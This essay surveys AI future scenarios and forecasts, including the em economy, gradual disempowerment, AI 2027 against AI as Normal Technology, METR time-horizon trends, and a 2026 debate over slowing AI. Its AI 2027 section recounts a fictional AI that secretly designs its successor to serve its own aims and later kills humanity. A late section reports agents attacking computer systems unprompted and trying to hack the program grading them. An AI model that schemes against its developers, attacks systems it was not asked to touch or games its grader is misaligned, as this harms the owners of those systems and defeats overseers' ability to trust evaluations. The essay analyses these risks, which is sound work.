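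Most of this scenario follows from ordinary economics. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50. Its owner can earn another $49 an hour by making a copy, and so can every competitor. They will keep making copies until the supply of workers drives the wage down to about $1. The number of ems would grow enormously, and each would earn little more than the cost of its hardware. Employers would copy the best workers, so most ems would descend from a few hundred people. Ordinary humans could not compete for jobs and would live off their investments, if they had any.

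Hanson also argues from past economic growth. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Each change made growth about 60 to 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This argument is much weaker than the one about wages, because it rests on only two earlier jumps and on rough guesses about prehistory.

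Researchers have since built very capable AI without copying anyone's brain, so Hanson's starting point now looks wrong. Readers can still work out which of his conclusions hold without it. His argument about wages assumes only that workers are cheap to copy, which is as true of AI programs as it is of ems. His conclusions about how ems would feel about love or retirement probably do not apply to AI programs, because they depend on ems having human minds. Few other scenarios can be checked this way, because few separate their assumptions so clearly from their conclusions.

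### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), also reasons from incentives, but starts closer to the technology that companies are building. It describes a future in which no AI seizes power and each system may do what its owner asked, but humanity still permanently loses control of its own affairs and might even die out.

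They assume that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, from accountant to companion, and that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people in order to function. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make things that people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police, so even a dictator can't mistreat everyone. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

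Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these pressures weakens if machines replace people in all these roles. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that do not, and governments face similar competition from rival states. Machines could keep spreading an ideology after it had ruined the people who believed in it.

A remedy in one area can also make things worse in another. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. In the milder version, people are rich but have very little say in decisions. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

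An important advantage of this argument over the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that it requires no claim about what goals an AI will have. Its weakest point is the assumption about why institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while. Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and police, however, so it doesn't show what would happen in a society that could do without human work.

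A different objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that every feedback loop in the scenario makes the problem worse and hardly anyone fights back. He thinks this is unrealistic, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and start conflicts. He expects so much conflict that there might be a "social singularity", in which the greatest disruption comes from people's reactions to the *expectation* of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

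Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and laws, and governments to use AI to stop protests before they begin. Jedlička is right that this is only one way the struggle could go, though he does not show that the resisters would win. In Slow Burn, one of the British scenarios, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI. In another, Transformation Economy, companies adopt it everywhere despite large protests. Gradual disempowerment is best read as a description of what would happen if nobody managed to change the incentives, not as a prediction that nobody will.

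### Stories written as warnings

David Wood, a futurist who chairs the group London Futurists, hopes to provoke some of that resistance. His *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (2024) contains four stories that begin with real events and continue into an invented future, and three of them end in catastrophe.

In "Too little too late", people ignore a series of warnings, beginning with the real WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. Terrorists then get an AI to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people, and a successor kills the rest. In "Paved with good intentions", a public debate about AI's many present harms drowns out people worried about extinction, and a cult's AI eventually launches nuclear missiles. In "The narrow corridor", the hopeful scenario, a party with absurd policies uses AI to manipulate a British election. Voters turn against it just in time, and the shock leads to an international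 agreement on safety.

"Blindsided" has the longest chain of causes:

1. A scientific report frightens politicians into secrecy.
2. They set up a global agency to license advanced AI.
3. Rival powers, including China, agree to join.
4. The agency secretly starts building AGI itself.
5. Spies pass its designs to outsiders.
6. The outsiders pull ahead by skipping safety checks.
7. The agency backs nuclear strikes on them.
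8. The strikes fail.
9. The agency cuts its own safety checks to catch up.
10. Its AGI kills 99.99% of humanity.

Wood chooses these steps himself, whereas Hanson derives his from a model, so a different writer could have had the agency catch the spies. Still, the story identifies a real danger in a policy that many people find reassuring, because a body set up to prevent a race might end up taking part in one. "Paved with good intentions" is less fair. It blames the disaster partly on people who campaign about discrimination and lost jobs, but the only evidence that attention to those problems would distract from the risk of extinction is the story itself, and many of the same laws could address both.

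Wood hopes that his catastrophe scenarios will be "self-blocking prophecies", meaning that people will act on them and prevent the catastrophes. Predictions that change the chance of an event because people act on them are called reflexive. They can also make the event more likely. In a standard example that Jedlička cites, customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The accuracy of reflexive warnings is hard to judge, because if no AI-designed virus appears, the warning may have worked or there may never have been much danger.

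### Why detail persuades

Answering a reader's comment, Wood explained that he writes narratives because they "lodge in people's minds". Psychologists have found that this has a cost. According to the conjunction rule, two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule when the extra event makes a better story. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an article on LessWrong, describes one of their experiments, conducted with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The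 typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

The analysts in the second group might reply that the question made them think of Poland, which perhaps nobody in the first group had done, and that a break in relations seems more likely with Poland in mind. The second group would then have made no error of logic, but the first group's estimate would have been too low. A reader commenting on *Conjunction Fallacy* similarly observed that one cannot tell from two inconsistent estimates which is wrong. A detailed scenario of an AI disaster might therefore make people overestimate the danger, or correct an earlier failure to imagine it.

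According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When the question was how many out of 100 men, only 25% made this mistake. Someone reading a scenario could similarly ask in how many of 100 futures it would come true. This would help with the logic, but they would have to guess the number because they can't observe those futures.

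A long story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If each of the ten steps in "Blindsided" had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. A reader who finds every step likely can easily conclude that the ending is likely too. For several of these steps, including the nuclear strikes, 80% is too high. The same calculation applies to any long single story, such as *AI 2027*, though a catastrophe could also come about in other ways.

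### When the probabilities exceed 100%

Writing several scenarios shows readers that no single story is certain, but it can still lead people to misjudge how likely the stories are. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through many possible futures for those countries and then judge how likely they were. The specialists raised their estimates for unusual outcomes without lowering the others to match, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in most of his research, were the most affected. They found it easy to imagine how each story could come true.

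For example, suppose an expert gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of staying together. A colleague then asks her to consider four ways it could break up. She gives each about 15%, which makes 60%. She still gives the country a 70% chance of staying together, so her total is now 130%. If she divides everything by 1.3 to get back to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 46%, up from 30%, although she has learned nothing new about the country.

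Long lists of AI futures can also lead readers to think an outcome is likely because many scenarios include it. *60+ Possible Futures*, a LessWrong list based partly on Tegmark's, encourages readers to assign a probability to each entry. Among its futures with AGI, people survive in 43 and die in 8. Someone who gave all 51 the same probability would put the chance of survival at 84%, only because it is easier to think of different ways to survive than different ways to be killed. It is safer to estimate the probability of survival first, then divide it among the scenarios in which people survive.

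The British scenarios avoid this problem because the office says that they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of several. Any probabilities assigned to them would not have to add up to 100%. This overlap also means that nobody will be able to say in 2030 that the set was wrong.

### Whether scenarios improve plans

Defenders of the method reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. An official who asks how hospitals would cope with falling tax revenue does not have to believe that revenue will fall. Scenarios are meant to help people find weak plans and think of new ideas, and an unlikely story can do both. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes its five scenarios as "thought-provoking" starting points, chosen for variety as well as plausibility. The reply is sound if people use scenarios only in this way, but it fails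 when a ministry has to divide a budget, because officials will then tend to spend more on whichever future they can picture most clearly.

Some evidence suggests that scenarios change how people think. In research published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities than they had before. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but Tetlock's results suggest that the effect can go too far.

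There is much less evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions. The best-known success is Shell's. In the early 1970s its planner Pierre Wack presented managers with a scenario in which oil producers forced up the price of oil. The price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and by most accounts Shell adapted faster than its competitors. But this is only one company, and much of the story comes from people who worked on the scenarios. Companies that wrote equally careful scenarios and were taken by surprise had little reason to publicise them.

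Most of the evidence on AI scenarios is about their use. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, and the health department's interviews helped make the stories more believable. Neither fact shows that the scenarios led to better policies. A government could test this by giving scenarios to some policy teams and not others, then comparing how well their plans held up when AI improved faster or slower than the teams had expected.

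## AI 2027 and its rival, AI as Normal Technology

Few scenarios give dates and figures that readers can check later. The best-known exception is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which tells a story, almost month by month, of how companies build superintelligence and what it then does to humanity. Later in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay with the opposite outlook. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout.

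*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest, and two others, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, had worked on AI safety and policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They published it through the AI Futures Project, a small research group.

### The story and its two endings

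The AI 2027 team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

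The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain:

- **Early 2026.** OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for its own research and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI.
- **Mid 2026.** China begins to merge its AI research into one national effort.
- **January 2027.** Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress. China steals it the next month.
- **March 2027.** Agent-3 programs better than any person, and OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies.
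- **September 2027.** Agent-4 surpasses the best human researchers and makes about a year's progress each week. The safety team finds signs that it is designing its successor to serve its own aims.
- **October 2027.** Someone leaks this to the press. A committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4's successor wins the trust of the government and the army, reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts down Agent-4 and returns to an older model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain builds safer systems from it, the United States makes a deal with China, and most people become rich, although a handful hold enormous power.

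Both endings of AI 2027 begin with the same AI system on the same date. They diverge because a committee votes differently in each, so even within the story, a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not have been enough to predict whether humanity would survive.

The online version of *AI 2027* calls its forecast "an impossible task" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI begins to speed up its own development. It says the climb during 2027, from a competent research engineer to something better than everyone at everything, could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A government would have far more chance to react in five years than in ten weeks.

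In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that AI 2027's level of detail makes it less likely to come true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out.

The date in the title has caused the most confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. These can differ partly because delays are often much longer than the time saved when things go well. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking six. A writer who picks the more likely duration for every step gets a ten-month story, but the ten steps would take 30 months on average.

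### The timelines model

The forecasts behind the scenario rely heavily on the "time horizon", a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually works several times faster.

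Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, used the trend in time horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does all the programming of a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. They gave considerable weight to a version of the trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

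*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. An AI with an infinite horizon could finish a project of any length.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, attacked this in a long LessWrong post, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was that the shape of the curve, for which titotal saw little evidence, largely determines the answer and the data hardly affect it. For example, a model on this curve that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 34 months, while one that starts at 15 seconds takes 39 months. Making the starting horizon 60 times shorter therefore delays the result by only five months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than two years.

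Lifland thanked titotal, acknowledged some mistakes by the team and corrected parts of the model. He also conceded that a graph the team had shared did not show the model's own curve. But he defended the accelerating trend, arguing that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require several new skills, whereas someone who can manage a ten-month project probably needs few new ones to manage a twenty-month project. He added that an AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so the trend must accelerate at some point.

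That is a good argument that the curve will bend, but it does not show when. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doublings have since become quicker, as Lifland's version predicted, though some of the change is due to changes in METR's tasks.

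titotal's other complaint was that people were treating a rough model as rigorous research and making life decisions because of it. Lifland thought a rough model better than an intuition nobody can inspect. He has a point, since titotal could find the weak assumption only because he and Jurkovic had written it down.

### Checking the early predictions

By autumn 2025 outsiders had begun to compare the scenario with events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post on LessWrong, found that essentially everything the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, a delay it described as "weeks, not months". But the scenario was only about five months old at the end of August, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace.

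In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published a check of its own forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that pace, the 29 months from AI 2027's publication to Agent-4 would become 45, ending around the start of 2029.

The overall figure combined very different results. The blog Second Thoughts observed that it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and the building of data centres. Revenue at the leading laboratories was 80% of the prediction. Uplift, the extra speed that AI gives to AI research, was only 17%, although the whole second half of the story depends on it. One of the graders replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

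Kokotajlo's forecasting record goes back further, to his August 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. In it he foresaw models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to become powerful, but one of the *AI 2027* authors has acknowledged that it has been less effective than feared. He was right about technology and a government's decision, but wrong about how millions of people would respond, which is much closer to the question of what AI will do to humanity.

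None of these checks tested that question. The graders could look up benchmark scores or company revenue, but not whether a future Agent-4 will have aims of its own or how a frightened committee will vote.

### Later dates, then much earlier ones

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later after publication, then earlier. The forecasts in the table are for different milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

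| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 |

The April revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Honest forecasters should revise in both directions, because if they could tell that their next revision would make the date earlier, they should already have made it earlier. The size of the revisions is more troubling, because anyone who had planned around the December date would have had to start again within a year.

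Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they urge both to do so. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their biggest reason was a study of Anthropic by a small METR team, which spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

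Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. They put that five months ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted. In February the same measure, uplift, had been at 17% of the prediction. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in nine months or nobody can yet measure it well, and probably both are true.

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and dropped to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Applying the same 80% to 1.4 gives an AI contribution of only about 1.3 times.

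Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the 1.7 into a date. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. They also filtered the thousands of possible histories that their full model generates, keeping only those that matched METR's finding. This gave February 2027, or somewhat later if the histories also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

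The full model is hard to trust here because, less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. The surviving histories are therefore unlikely runs of a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues admit they do not yet know why. The simpler methods' agreement on 2027 or 2028 is better evidence, though most of them depend on similar data from the same period.

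### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they imply. He points out that METR ruled out training as the explanation, but not the computing power spent on experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling this computing power from its usual level would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

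He also doubts staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. That implies their work is about 1.3 times faster, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster.

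Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives at most about 1.4 times. That matches METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, but leaves much of the doubling unexplained. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI answers suggest.

His more basic objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that machines will soon do this research. They expect the next stage to be slow because AI must learn from data in law, medicine or politics that no laboratory can generate for itself, so a speed-up inside Anthropic is not evidence against their view.

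### How far a trend can be extended

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives other doubling times, depending on the year the calculation starts. The table projects the 27-hour horizon two years ahead at each rate.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in November 2028 |
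|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | 290 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 1,300 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 2,700 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 8,000 hours |

In working time, these range from seven weeks to four years. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up.

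The current horizon is less certain than its doubling time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. This matters little for a long extrapolation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about four months, whereas the choice between the table's first and last rows changes the result 27-fold.

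Equal multiples in task length may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early rise in the chart may therefore reflect less progress than it appears to.

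A horizon also describes a particular kind of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people it times are new to the project. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

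*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data released by OpenAI and Google on AI's success at their own staff's work. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's data.

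The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Naam acknowledges the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of all requests fail because the instructions are unusable or a file is missing, nobody could reach 80% at any task length, and the measured horizon would be very short however able the AI was. He also has little data from Anthropic, which might be well ahead of the other two.

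Even a perfect measurement would not determine the social outcome. An AI that could carry out a 2,700-hour project might cure a disease for a hospital or plan a coup for a general. In *AI 2027*, the horizon is the same in both endings at the time of the vote. A horizon of 290 hours would not guarantee safety or stability either, because an AI that can do seven weeks of skilled work alone could still help a dictator watch a population, or replace many office workers if employers chose to use it that way. The difference between 290 and 2,700 hours mainly affects how long people have to prepare.

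### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect AI to have very large effects, but they reject the idea that it is a separate species or an agent that will decide humanity's future.

Much of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is about speed. The paper distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, individuals starting to use them, and whole industries reorganising around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work, which took decades.

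Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a doctor who had done so usually suspected an infection already. Hospitals that have been through this will test the next product for longer.

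The other main argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is that intelligence gives less control over the world than the chess comparison suggests. Randomness in the world limits how well some tasks can be done. The paper predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It focuses on AI's power, which it argues people can limit without first perfecting AI's goals. Engineers already limit other systems by giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically when it does something unusual. The paper predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI.

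"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a policy of resilience, meaning measures that help in many futures, such as defending computer networks, reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping several competing developers. The paper argues that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should not adopt drastic measures that make sense only if one forecast is right. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for example, would leave the world dependent on those companies and concentrate power in them.

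Each camp's argument partly fails to address the other's. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses AI on its own code, in its own data centres, before most of the economy has changed at all, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a system has to act in the outside world to threaten anyone, and that it will meet defences there. Whether those defences hold depends on how much faster the laboratory advances than everyone else.

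Resilience also relies on a forecast, though a weaker one. It assumes that early failures will do little enough damage for people to recover and learn. Most accidents fit that assumption, but the race ending would not. Someone who expects that ending would still want secure networks and protection for whistleblowers, but would consider them nowhere near enough.

### How the normal view has fared

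By late 2026, events had supported the argument about diffusion more strongly than the argument about AI's limits. AI has not yet had a large effect on growth or employment, as most of the LEAP panel forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted the gap between benchmarks and daily work in Naam's data. Kapoor welcomed METR's new judgement tasks and said he was not surprised that AI fell short on them.

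But businesses and consumers have been quick to pay for AI. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, so at least one of them was earning well above OpenBrain's rate. Firms may still be slow to reorganise around AI, just as they bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories, but rapid sales make it harder to argue that AI adoption will take as long as electrification did.

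Recent results cast doubt on the prediction about forecasting. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, including many about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that matching the best people is not meaningfully outperforming them, and that a near-tie is what we should expect if noise limits how accurate any forecaster can be. This reply would fail if AI became clearly more accurate than the best people.

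METR's findings at Anthropic are awkward for *AI as Normal Technology* too, because feedback from AI to AI research is the one process that could outpace slow institutions. Yet its thesis covers decades, so twenty months of evidence can neither refute it nor do much to confirm it. The absence of mass unemployment in 2026 is what both camps expected, since *AI 2027* describes AI taking only some jobs by the end of that year.

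### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning roughly AI that can do everything people can do, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about when, or whether, strong AGI will exist. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, and that AI would be at least as important as the internet.

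They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI therefore must not make important decisions or control critical systems. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They wanted companies to be more open about their systems, outside auditors to check them, and governments to employ people who can follow what the laboratories are doing.

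They also agreed that an intelligence explosion hidden inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Outsiders still find this difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the team could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable if AI really is accelerating research, but without the evidence, governments and rival forecasters cannot check the finding that changed the forecasts most.

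## The argument of September 2026 over slowing AI down

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he publicly accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they raced to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

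Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed much of what the departing researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger considered current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

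That Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

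He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

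Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each new model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose that companies stop training new models.

### Support from rivals, opposition from governments

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that heads of rival laboratories agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later. That evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

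President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' fears "a hoax". Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because rules that could bankrupt the leading companies would not easily protect them from competitors.

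Sacks also challenged the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but not a decisive one. Even a sincere company might wait for the others to slow down, because it may lose customers if it slows down alone.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI runs on, praised Coxon's courage but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day because investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending. Huang has an obvious financial interest in the question, but AI executives have given his view some support, saying that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, although their failures can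 do more harm.

Beijing objected to a different part of the essay, in which Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

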